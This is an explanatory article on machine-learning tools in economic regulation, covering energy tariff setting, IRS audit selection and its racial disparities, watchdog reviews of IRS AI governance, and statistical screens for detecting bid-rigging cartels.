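# Machine-learning decision support in economic regulation and the auditing of automated policy decisions

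## What regulators decide, and where machine learning enters

Economic regulation consists of public rules on prices, competition, finance and taxation, and their enforcement. ESCWA's *Regulation*, a United Nations glossary entry taken from a 1993 text of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines regulation as rules that governments impose, backed by penalties, to change the economic behaviour of people and firms. The definition covers price limits, caps on profit, disclosure duties and ownership ceilings. Elsewhere, the OECD uses a narrower sense that excludes competition law, because competition law prohibits certain conduct while economic regulation constrains businesses in order to correct market failures. The broad sense suits a discussion of machine learning better because cartel offices, tax authorities and energy regulators face much the same statistical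 problems.

Machine learning fits a model to past examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Regulators often use it for decision support, in which a tool produces a score, forecast or draft that an official should weigh before deciding. Some systems make automated decisions, which take effect without a person judging the individual case.

### Rules, markets and cases

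A regulator makes rules, monitors markets and enforces the rules against particular people or firms. Each task has its own kind of tool.

Making rules includes setting a tariff or a tax rate and writing the legal text. Tools for this work estimate a proposed rule's effects, sometimes by simulating a whole economy under it. They also help with drafting, as language models (AI systems trained on text) now do for some US regulations. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* describes a system under development at Germany's Federal Statistical Office to find the passages in a draft law that change firms' compliance costs and predict whether those costs will be low or high.

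Monitoring covers a whole market and starts without a suspect. Hunt (2017), then head of data science at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in the speech *From Maps to Apps* that the authority took in over 20 million share transactions a day. Monitoring tools look for groups and outliers. The FCA's analysts ran a clustering algorithm on 1.5 million current accounts, specifying the number of groups but not who belonged in them. The algorithm divided overdraft users into groups ranging from occasional to almost permanent users. Competition authorities use screens, which are bid or price statistics that tend to look different when firms collude.

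Each enforcement decision concerns a single firm or taxpayer, and the typical tool is a risk score, which ranks cases by how likely or costly a violation is. The US Internal Revenue Service uses risk-scoring models to pick tax returns for examination. In Trento, in northern Italy, the agency that pays farmers for land management used a model of the riskiest payment requests to revise its inspection criteria.

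Uptake is uneven. AI and data tools had become the norm among 25 competition authorities surveyed, according to *AI ubiquitous in global antitrust enforcement, report finds* (Global Competition Review, 2025). Tax administrations use AI mainly to detect evasion and fraud, according to *Tax Agencies Using AI Mainly To Flag Fraud, OECD Says* (Olivo, 2026). The OECD described energy, water, transport and telecoms regulators as being at an early stage of adoption, but it relied partly on an April 2024 meeting, so the situation has probably changed.

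### One electricity price, three questions

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, caps what suppliers may charge households on default tariffs. A bill has a standing charge, a fixed amount per day, and a unit rate, a price per kilowatt-hour. The Warm Home Discount gives poorer households a £150 rebate. Every other customer's bill helps to pay for it, at about £39 a year for a typical home with gas and electricity. The UK government's *Warm Home Discount (WHD)* consultation, opened in December 2025, proposed moving that £39 from the standing charge to the unit rate.

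Setting the new rate requires a forecast of how much energy households will use next year. The addition to the unit rate is the sum to be recovered divided by the forecast consumption. A model can make this forecast from weather and past use without explaining why people consume what they do. Errors still cost money, because suppliers collect too little in a mild winter. One large supplier estimated the swing in an extreme year at the low tens of millions of pounds. In its *Warm Home Discount (WHD)* (2026) response, the UK government decided to correct any industry-wide gap in the following year.

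A higher unit rate may also change how much people use, and a forecast made under the old price has no bearing on that. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separated the two problems with a pair of toy cases. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. Someone planning a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. In their notation a policymaker chooses $X_0$, an outcome $Y$ follows, and the payoff is $\pi(X_0, Y)$. The effect of a small change in the choice is

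$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term depends on the level of $Y$, so it requires a prediction. The final factor, $\partial Y/\partial X_0$, is a causal effect, which is zero for the umbrella. The first term is absent for the rain dance.

An electricity price involves both terms. The choice is the price $p$, the outcome is the quantity $q$ that households buy, and the payoff is the revenue $pq$. The first term is $q$, which the forecast supplies. The second is $p \cdot dq/dp, which requires an estimate of the price elasticity, the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −0.37, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 3.7% and raises revenue by about 6%. With an elasticity of −0.09, the same price rise cuts consumption by only 0.9% and raises revenue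 by about 9%.

Both elasticities come from existing research. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (Kudela, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) gathered 4,720 estimates from 462 studies. Short-run estimates average −0.37 in studies that simply regress consumption on price, and −0.09 in studies that use experiments or price changes not caused by consumers' own behaviour. The simple regressions are biased because consumption also affects price: tariffs charge according to use, regulators react to growing demand, and an average price worked out from a bill is the bill divided by consumption. Publication bias explains part of the gap, and correcting for it shrinks the simple-regression average to about −0.25. The better evidence consists of only 81 short-run estimates from eight studies. After adjustment for differences between studies, its 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.25,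 so a moderate response remains possible. Over the long run, as people replace buildings and appliances, the bias-corrected figure across all study designs is −0.38.

A model can therefore forecast next January's demand well and still give a regulator the wrong estimate of a price change's effect. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, connects this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data may break down once the policy changes and people adapt to it. Causal machine learning tries to estimate from historical records what would have happened without the policy. Shahar, Lessmann and Pele (2025), in *Causality analysis of electricity market liberalization on electricity price*, used it to estimate that liberalisation lowered US electricity prices by 7% in the short term. Such estimates depend on assumptions that the data cannot test, chiefly that the analyst has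 observed everything that influenced both the policy and the outcome. A regulator can also run a trial. Ofgem's *Lower standing charge tariffs* announced a one-year pilot from April 2026 in which customers pay about £150 less in standing charges and, in most cases, a higher unit rate. Customers choose whether to join, and low users have the most reason to, so a plain comparison with everyone else would mix the tariff's effect with existing differences between the households that join and those that don't.

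Optimisation uses the forecast and the causal estimate to search for the rule that does best on a stated goal. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, call the machine-learning version policy learning. An algorithm compares candidate rules by the average outcome each would produce and keeps the best. Someone must first define a good outcome. The formula above leaves out this step too, since Kleinberg and colleagues take the payoff function as known. Revenue is an unsuitable goal because demand is so unresponsive that every price rise brings in more money, so the search would keep raising the price without end.

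Fairness is a more plausible goal, but it can mean several things. On the UK government's figures, moving the £39 leaves 16.5 million households better off by an average of £16 a year and 12.0 million worse off by an average of £22. The gains and losses both total £264 million, so the change only shifts money between households. A regulator who wants most households to gain should make the move. A regulator who cares about the average low-income household should also make it, but only narrowly, because 2.8 million of these households gain £17 and 1.9 million lose £22, a net gain of a little over £1 per household. A regulator who wants to protect people with heavy needs they cannot avoid should leave the charge where it is, as the consultation's examples suggest.

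| Household | Yearly use | Bill change from the move alone | Bill change with the 2025 Budget measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low use | 7.5 MWh gas, 1.8 MWh electricity | −£17 | −£105 |
| Typical, gas and electricity | 11.5 MWh gas, 2.7 MWh electricity | −£4 | −£138 |
| Gas heating, high medical need | 25 MWh gas, 4 MWh electricity | +£29 | −£195 |
| Rural, poor energy efficiency | 30 MWh gas, 3 MWh electricity | +£33 | −£172 |
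| Electric storage heating, high use | 12.5 MWh electricity | +£47 | −£395 |

In February 2026 the UK government decided to make the move, citing fairness to low users and the support of 657 of the 778 respondents. It answered the objection about heavy users by saying that the Budget measures would cut their bills by far more. Their bills do fall overall, but the home with storage heaters still pays £47 more than it would have under the Budget measures alone. Ofgem once faced the same kind of trade-off over the costs of failed suppliers and made the opposite choice. Which?'s *Ofgem decides against taking supplier failure costs out of standing charges* reported that Ofgem kept those costs in the standing charge because some disabled and elderly people with high use would have lost out unfairly. A better demand forecast or a more precise elasticity estimate would not show which decision was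 right.

### How much the tool decides

Delegation is the degree to which a tool's output settles a decision. It runs from advice, through a default that people must overturn, to a decision in itself:

- Advice: an FCA model learns from past rule breaches, predicts new ones and passes the predictions to a team that decides what to do next.
- A default: at Peru's water regulator, software writes the inspection report from the inspector's recorded data, and a specialist who disagrees has to correct it.
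- A decision: in Israel, an automated process handles the good-standing approvals that over 23,000 non-profit organisations need each year, and staff concentrate on the cases it flags.

The Peruvian and Israeli examples come from the OECD, which reports that the Israeli system cut the average response time from 45 days to one hour. A single system can also combine different degrees of automation. The German cost estimator, for example, will supply the figure itself when it predicts low costs and leave the expensive cases to people.

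A tool's influence on decisions in practice may differ from its formal role. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues review evidence that people sometimes rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions and sometimes reject good ones. On a child-welfare hotline, less experienced call workers relied on the risk score more than senior colleagues did, so a tool meant only to advise may in effect determine the decisions of newer staff.

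### Labels, thresholds and mistakes

To train a risk model, an agency needs past cases with known outcomes. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "this return was adjusted" or "this firm broke the rule". Labels record what an institution found, which can differ from what happened. Hunt mentions this difficulty at the FCA, where the records over-represent firms the authority had already chosen to examine. A violation that nobody investigated is either recorded as compliance or missing from the data.

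The model then gives each new case a score, and the agency sets a threshold, the score above which it acts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 firms are breaking a rule, and the threshold produces 300 flags, of which 120 are correct. The other 180 are false positives, meaning compliant firms. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 120 out of 300, or 40%. The tool also misses 80 violators. Suppose a stricter threshold produces 100 flags, of which 70 are correct. Precision rises to 70% and only 30 compliant firms face an inspection, but the tool misses 130 violators. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a needless inspection is compared with a missed violation, which is again a question of goals.

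Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for precision when violations are rare. In the same example, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

### Two kinds of audit, and three questions of governance

A tax audit examines a taxpayer's return, while in an algorithm audit someone other than a decision system's operators examines the system against stated criteria. Both can occur at one agency, when a model selects returns for tax audits and an outside body audits the model. The outside body may be a national audit office, the independent state institution that audits government.

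How far anyone can hold a tool's users to account depends on who can examine the system, who can change or stop it, and who answers to the people it harms. This is easy to establish for the Warm Home Discount, because the government published its household figures, invited objections, gave reasons for its decision and can reverse it. It is often harder for tools used inside agencies. The OECD recommends naming who is responsible for each element of a system's output and who is responsible for reviewing it, yet Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025) reported that most governments lack the processes to measure the effects of their AI systems as a whole. A firm or taxpayer that a risk score wrongly selects may never learn that the score existed, and so has little to contest.

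## Choosing which tax returns to examine: the US Internal Revenue Service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes in the United States and examines a small fraction of the returns it receives. People filed about 148 million individual returns for the 2014 tax year, and the IRS picked 780,627 of them, roughly one in 190, for ordinary examinations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked out which taxpayers the agency had picked and why. Most of the team were academics, but one member worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury Department. The IRS showed some of the team how it selects returns, though its policy limited what they could publish. The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

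### From return to recorded result

To select returns for examination, the IRS starts with the income, deductions and credits listed on each return. It can compare these with the wages that employers report and, where a claim involves children, with birth records and state custody rulings. Many returns with obvious contradictions never reach a formal examination, because the agency corrects arithmetic itself and may write to two people who claim the same child, asking them to resolve the conflict. The IRS therefore uses the models mostly to find less obvious errors.

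The IRS uses risk scores in some of its many programmes for selecting returns. Some programmes rank returns by all the errors they probably contain, and examiners then read the selected returns and decide which items to question. The narrower Dependent Database combines fixed rules with risk scores to find people who claim tax credits they don't qualify for. In 2014 it selected about three-quarters of the examined returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

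The EITC supports people with low and middle earnings. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the IRS pays them the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 to a worker without children and up to $6,143 to one with three or more. To count toward the credit, a child generally has to be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year. Claimants can easily make mistakes about these conditions, and it is hard for them to prove that they meet them.

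An agency works down its ranked list until its examiners are fully occupied, so the cut-off depends on staffing as well as on the score. Examiners then handle each case by letter or in a meeting. About 70% of recent examinations were done by letter, as were 94% of those of EITC claimants in 2014. In the letter, the IRS requests documents on a few points, and it generally disallows the claim if it receives no reply by the deadline. About two-thirds of EITC examinations begin before the agency has paid the refund, and in those cases the household goes without the money until the case closes.

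Software selects Dependent Database cases without an examiner looking at the return first. This automated decision can freeze a refund before anyone at the agency has judged the case. Newer tools don't typically work this way. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US national audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that most of the IRS's AI tools for compliance and fraud give a score or recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the case.

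Each examination ends with a recorded adjustment, which may be zero. A later model could use this adjustment as a training label, but the IRS and its watchdog inside the Treasury Department, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), have argued for years about whether it should. In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level Could Enhance Examination Productivity* (2019), TIGTA wanted the IRS to use examination results to improve its older return score, known as DIF. The IRS replied that the results in the report offered nothing it could act on.

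According to Accounting Today, the IRS trained its newer models on current return data instead of past examination results. Without those results, a model can find returns that look unusual, but an unusual return may be correct. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine the models.

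### The returns nobody examined

TIGTA's recommendation is sensible for checking whether a model selects the right returns, but riskier for training one, because the IRS learns the truth only about returns it examines. If it examines 100 of 1,000 returns because each shows some warning sign, and finds errors in 40, its records will look the same whether the other 900 contain 10 errors or 300. A model trained on the 100 gets better at finding the errors the IRS already looks for, but not at finding others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

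When the IRS examines a return by letter and disallows a credit because the taxpayer never answered, its records show an adjustment, but Elzayn and colleagues point out that the taxpayer may still have been eligible. Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. A model trained on these results would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters.

Random examinations avoid the selection problem. Under its National Research Program, the IRS drew about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014 and had examiners go through each one almost line by line. The sample is stratified, meaning that the IRS samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others. Analysts correct for this by weighting each return according to its group's sampling rate. If the IRS examines one return in 10,000 from a group, that return counts as 10,000. The weighted results then represent all taxpayers, including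 those whom no risk score would have flagged.

Random examinations are expensive, and they put people through an intensive check without any grounds for suspicion. They made up only about 2% of all examinations for 2014. They also miss some errors, mainly at the top of the income distribution.

The IRS has since tried using AI to choose the research sample too. In June 2024, GAO found that the agency had not finished documenting key components and technical specifications of those models, MeriTalk reported. The documentation matters because the weighting only works if analysts know how likely each return was to enter the sample. If a model sets those chances and nobody has written down how, the best source of unbiased labels becomes much harder to use. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, Accounting Today reported.

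### What the score should predict

Even with perfect labels, an agency has to decide what the model should look for. Suppose return A has an 80% chance of containing a $1,000 error, and return B has a 20% chance of containing a $20,000 error. An agency that ranks returns by the probability of an error picks A, while one that ranks them by expected dollars picks B, because multiplying the probability by the amount gives $800 for A and $4,000 for B.

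Both rankings are defensible. Ranking by probability gives high precision, since about eight in ten returns like A contain an error. Eight in ten examinations of returns like B would be of compliant taxpayers, but the average examination would bring in five times as much money as for returns like A.

Examination costs can reverse the choice between A and B again. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the IRS spends an average of $369.70 examining an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 examining any other EITC return. If B is an EITC return with substantial business income and A is one without, the agency can examine 16 returns like A for the price of one like B, and should expect to find $12,800 in errors instead of $4,000. An agency with a fixed budget might therefore prefer returns like A, at least until it runs out of them.

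The IRS also had to decide which errors to count. One return can both claim a child who doesn't qualify and leave out business income. The IRS could pursue everything the taxpayer underreported, or only the part that comes from overclaimed credits. For the Dependent Database it chose only the credits, which greatly affected who was examined.

### Examination rates by race

The IRS doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so its selection software never saw it and Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it. They used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding, which starts from the share of the population that is Black and updates it using a person's name and address:

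$$\Pr[B=1\mid F,S,G]=\frac{\Pr[F\mid B=1]\,\Pr[S\mid B=1]\,\Pr[G\mid B=1]\,\Pr[B=1]}{\sum_{j=0}^{1}\Pr[F\mid B=j]\,\Pr[S\mid B=j]\,\Pr[G\mid B=j]\,\Pr[B=j]}$$

Here $B=1$ means that the taxpayer is Black, $F$ is the first name, $S$ the surname and $G$ the census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. As an invented example, suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black. If someone's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the block group five times as common, the odds that the person is Black rise from 12:88 to 360:88, or a probability of about 80%.

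The formula assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives share surnames and often live near each other. The team tested the estimates on about 2.5 million taxpayers whom Treasury economists had matched to North Carolina voter records. Voters there had to state their race until 1993 and could choose to do so afterwards. The estimated probabilities agreed reasonably well with the stated races.

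Having only a probability for each person still distorts any comparison between groups, so Elzayn and colleagues calculated the gap in two ways that err in opposite directions. The lower estimate splits each taxpayer between the groups. Someone with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a person in the Black average and 0.2 of a person in the other. If $b_i$ is that probability, and $Y_i$ is 1 when the IRS examined the return and 0 when it didn't, the estimated gap is

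$$\hat D_p=\frac{\sum_i b_iY_i}{\sum_i b_i}-\frac{\sum_i(1-b_i)Y_i}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}$$

Splitting each person between the groups by probability shrinks the measured difference between them. In an extreme case, half the population is Black and names and addresses give no information about race, so everyone gets a 50% probability of being Black. If the IRS examines 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of the rest, the estimated examination rate is 2% for both groups.

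The higher estimate, $\hat D_l$, comes from fitting a straight line to examination rates against $b_i$ and reading off the difference between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. It overshoots if people with typically Black names or neighbourhoods face more examinations for some other reason, such as low income, whatever their own race. In large samples the two estimates relate to the true gap $D$ as follows:

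$$D_p=D-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B\mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)},\qquad D_l=D+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

If both covariance terms are positive, the true gap must lie between the two estimates. Both were positive in the North Carolina data, for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For people who don't claim the EITC, the team couldn't establish the sign of the term that the upper limit depends on, so that limit is less certain.

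On the lower estimate, the IRS examined 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The higher estimate puts the gap at 1.34 points. The agency examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The result changed little when the team estimated race from geography alone, and the figures were similar for returns from 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. Another team, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, found the disparity in a separate national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments.

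Differences among EITC claimants explain 70% to 73% of the gap in examination rates between Black and other taxpayers, though other ways of dividing up the gap give figures from 32% to 83%. A long-standing explanation is that Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS examines claimants more than four times as often as other people. In the main calculation, this accounts for about a fifth of the gap. On the lower estimate, the IRS examined 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependants, at over four percentage points. Among people who didn't claim the EITC, it was between 0.10 and 0.18 points.

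### Changing the goal in simulation

Elzayn and colleagues combined the random examinations with the ordinary ones to check whether the IRS examined Black claimants more often because they underreported more tax. Black claimants did tend to underreport larger amounts, but the IRS also examined them more often than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts. Underreporting could therefore explain only part of the difference in examination rates, and something in the selection process had to account for the rest.

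The team then treated the randomly examined EITC returns as a small population whose errors were all known. They ranked the returns according to different goals, selected from the top until they reached the IRS's actual EITC examination rate of 1.45%, and checked which taxpayers were selected. Two rankings used the true errors, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on much the same information as the IRS has.

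| How returns were ranked | Examination rate, Black claimants | Examination rate, other claimants | Average underreporting | Underreported business income | Wrongly claimed dependant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – | – |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% | 80% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% | 33% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% | 27% |
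| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% | 4% |

Ranking by total underreporting reversed the disparity because it gave priority to EITC claimants who run businesses and hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify. These claimants owe the most, and they are disproportionately not Black. A model that predicts only overclaimed credits ranks them low, because the credit is capped and most of what they owe is tax on the hidden income.

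Examiners found a child who didn't meet the rules on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they suggest that family structure is part of the reason. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and someone who lives with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child even if they help to support that child.

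The goal explains only part of the gap, and prediction errors seem to widen it. Ranking by true credit overclaims produces a gap of 1.08 percentage points, ranking by predicted overclaims produces 1.75, and the IRS's actual selection produced 1.96. The team found that errors in the Dependent Database's measure of whether someone has wrongly claimed a child differ by race. They also found that birth certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns are considerably more likely to lack information about the father, which would make it harder for the IRS to confirm that a man is entitled to claim a child. The disparity did not appear to be driven by ranking returns by the chance of an overclaim instead of its expected size, which is the choice between returns A and B.

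The evidence about the IRS's real system is indirect, because the researchers couldn't publish the details of the actual models and used a stand-in. The stand-in is a good match, with rates of 2.84% and 1.09% against the real 3.00% and 1.04%, and government documents confirm that the Dependent Database is meant to find ineligible credit claims. Because selection for EITC examinations is largely automated and race-blind, the researchers are confident that nobody at the IRS was treating otherwise identical returns differently by race. They don't extend this conclusion to higher earners, whose selection may involve more human judgement.

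Serious arguments support the agency's practice. About a quarter of EITC spending consists of improper payments, and the government lists the credit as a high-priority programme for reducing them. Auditing by letter also costs little. Heavy enforcement dates back to a 1997 political deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in exchange for more examinations. However, Congress doesn't require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other underreporting, so the agency could change its goal without new legislation.

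If the IRS changed how it selects EITC returns but kept the same examination rate, the share of examined EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of examining EITC returns would rise nearly tenfold. The extra underreporting detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would have to find more examiners, so in the short run it would probably have to examine fewer EITC returns. The IRS commissioner wrote to Senator Ron Wyden about the disparities in September 2023, and the agency said it would study whether examiners could check more business deductions by letter, which would make the change cheaper.

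### The IRS in 2026

Examining business income takes experience, and the IRS has lost a lot of it. In 2022 Congress gave the agency about $79.4 billion to spend over several years, but later laws cut the usable amount to about $25.9 billion. Large staff reductions followed in 2025. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's view that the remaining headcount is in line with historical levels, but that the cuts came quickly and took many experienced employees.

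The cuts also affected the teams that build and oversee the models. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS's research and analytics unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of the unit's staff in January 2025. The team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its people. Another team, under the chief technology officer, paused or suspended its support for 10 of 11 AI projects. The IRS had not identified which AI skills it needed and had no plan to replace the ones it had lost. A hiring freeze would have blocked much of such a plan, so the agency was relying on training its remaining staff.

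Over the same period, the number of AI projects kept growing. GAO counted 126 active uses in June 2025, up from the 10 the IRS reported in August 2022, though part of the rise came from the IRS listing older systems for the first time. Of the 126, 43 dealt with tax compliance or fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The IRS estimated that its two main AI units spent over $58 million in the 2024 fiscal year, and that the research and analytics unit alone spent over $28 million in 2025. Neither figure includes all staff costs.

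GAO also described how having fewer examiners can make the models worse. Fewer examinations produce fewer recorded results, and IRS officials said the agency might not have enough data to train new models or to update old ones after a change in tax law. With weaker models, the remaining examiners would examine more returns that need no correction. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns, because the programme might have no staff left to examine the returns the model selected.

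GAO made eight recommendations, including one for an AI skills plan, and the IRS agreed to all of them. Six months later, TIGTA reviewed how carefully the IRS manages the risks of the models it already uses. According to Targeted News Service, the report is titled *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* and dated 24 September 2026. TIGTA chose five deployed systems that help select the IRS's casework. All five were "high-impact", a federal category that replaced an earlier one for AI affecting people's rights or safety.

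Two of the five had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, and the assessments for the other three predated M-25-21, the White House memo that sets the current requirements. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. Staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have, but without records nobody else can tell what they checked or repeat the checks. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reported that managers in the research unit accepted the value of better documentation but had not made it a priority.

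Data quality is a concern because all five systems draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse. ExecutiveGov noted a warning on the warehouse's own web page not to rely on its data in place of the original systems when making operational decisions, and deciding whom to examine is surely one of those. The IRS said it had put standard data-quality checks in place on 13 July 2026 and promised to finish the missing impact assessments by November. TIGTA counted 225 AI uses at the IRS in December 2025, so problems in five hand-picked systems don't give a failure rate for the whole agency. The problems still matter because these systems affect which taxpayers come under scrutiny, and such systems should have the best records.

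### Keeping the criteria secret

The IRS keeps the details of selection confidential so that taxpayers can't manipulate their chances of being examined. If the agency revealed that it looks closely at businesses whose expenses exceed 70% of their income, dishonest owners would claim 69%. More than 95% of taxpayers file through a professional preparer or guided software, so a leaked threshold could spread across many returns within one filing season. The rule would then stop predicting evasion, and the IRS would need new random examinations to find out which patterns now do.

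Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Taxpayers can appeal the result of an examination within the IRS or in federal court, but they have little way of learning that their return scored highly because, for example, a birth certificate didn't name the father. No single taxpayer could have discovered the racial disparity either, since it only shows up across millions of returns. Finding it required access to confidential tax records. Treasury economists matched taxpayers with voter files behind a firewall, and Treasury reviewed the results before publication. This arrangement kept the selection criteria confidential and still produced a damaging finding about the agency, but it depended on the agency's cooperation.

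The argument that disclosure would help evaders is strong for thresholds and for the weight a model gives each item on a return, but much weaker for the model's goal. The Dependent Database's purpose has been public since at least 2015, and knowing that the IRS looks for ineligible credit claims hardly helps anyone make one. Yet knowing the goal helped Elzayn and colleagues build a simulation that came close to the real disparity. Publishing examination rates by race or income would likewise help evaders very little.

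Little information about the IRS's other systems is public. Of the 126 AI uses in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were research projects exempt from it, and a supplement by GAO (2026) gives details of 57 others. GAO also found contracted AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing even from the agency's internal list. More than a quarter of the entries on that list lacked an explanation of how the system was supposed to benefit the IRS. Fear of evasion can't justify the gaps in the internal list or the missing test records that TIGTA found, since the IRS could have kept the list and the records confidential.

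## Finding cartels in public tenders

The signs of a cartel lie in how bids relate to one another, often across many tenders and several public buyers. A rigged bid usually doesn't look suspicious on its own, as a tax return can. It may be complete, well presented and plausibly priced, and the official who opens it has little reason to connect it with the other bids.

In a tender, a public body invites firms to bid for a contract. Firms rig it when they agree beforehand who will win. Often the other firms submit cover bids, which are meant to lose. In bid rotation the firms take turns winning, and in bid suppression some of them agree not to bid. In 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten construction firms over £60 million for rigging bids for demolition and asbestos removal. According to the CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), one firm sent its pricing document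 to a rival with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this", and told a second rival to go 10% to 12% above. Some winners agreed to compensate the losers, in one case with more than £500,000, and some firms used false invoices to hide the arrangement.

Authorities have mostly learned of cartels from insiders, especially members who confess in return for leniency. Leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022). This decline is one reason for the interest in statistical detection.

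### Two screens worked by hand

The coefficient of variation measures how widely the bids in a tender $t$ spread around their average. It is the standard deviation of the bids, $s_t$, divided by their mean, $\mu_t$:

$$CV_t=\frac{s_t}{\mu_t}$$

The relative distance compares the gap between the two lowest bids, $b_{1t}$ and $b_{2t}$, with the standard deviation of the losing bids:

$$RD_t=\frac{b_{2t}-b_{1t}}{s_{t,\text{losing}}}$$

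Collusion tends to reduce the spread of the bids and widen the gap between the lowest bid and the others. Cartel members don't bid low, and they can't bid absurdly high because the buyer has some idea of a reasonable price, so their bids bunch together. But the cartel also leaves a gap between the intended winner's bid and the cover bids, which are meant to lose. Buyers often weigh quality and references as well as price, so a close second bid might win by accident.

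Here are two invented tenders for the same road, with bids in thousands of Swiss francs:

| | Bids | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Standard deviation, losing bids | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 900, 930, 1,000, 1,060, 1,110 | 1,000 | 87.5 | 8.7% | 77.7 | 0.39 |
| Rigged | 1,060, 1,105, 1,115, 1,125, 1,135 | 1,108 | 29.1 | 2.6% | 12.9 | 3.5 |

The gap between the two lowest bids is 30 in one tender and 45 in the other, which is weak evidence of rigging by itself. The relative distance differs so much because the losing bids in the rigged tender are very close together. The buyer also pays 160,000 francs more in the rigged tender, but neither screen measures that, so an authority can calculate both screens without knowing what the road should have cost.

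### Training a model on proven cartels

For *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2018), Huber and Imhof collected 483 road-construction tenders from four Swiss cartels, 300 from the cartel periods and 183 from afterwards. Imhof worked at the Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO), and a journal published the final version in 2019. The coefficient of variation averaged 3.5% in rigged tenders and 7.9% in competitive ones, while the relative distance averaged 2.7 in rigged tenders and 0.8 in competitive ones. But some rigged tenders had a coefficient above 13%, and some competitive ones were below 2%. Because no single cut-off for the coefficient separates the two groups, Huber and Imhof used a model that combines several screens.

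Their simplest model shows how this works. It uses the coefficient of variation, in percent, and a close relative of the relative distance, $A$, which divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the average step between neighbouring losing bids:

$$\Pr(\text{rigged})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=1.51-0.47\,CV+0.95\,A$$

In the competitive tender above, the losing bids are 60 apart on average, so $A$ is 30/60, or 0.5, and the model gives an 11% probability of collusion. In the rigged tender, $A$ is 45/10, or 4.5, and the probability is 99%.

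Lasso fits the same kind of equation but starts with many more predictors, including the squares and products of the screens. It chooses the coefficients that maximize the fit to the known cases minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors, often to exactly zero. The two screens in the earlier equation kept by far the largest coefficients.

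A random forest classifies tenders without an equation by growing many decision trees, each on a random sample of past tenders. Each tree splits its tenders repeatedly, each time using whichever of a few randomly selected screens best separates rigged tenders from competitive ones. One tree might first split tenders at a coefficient of variation of 5%, then split only those below 5% at a relative distance of 1. Because the available screens vary, the trees differ, and the forest averages their predictions. Huber and Imhof combined a random forest with a neural network and another set of trees.

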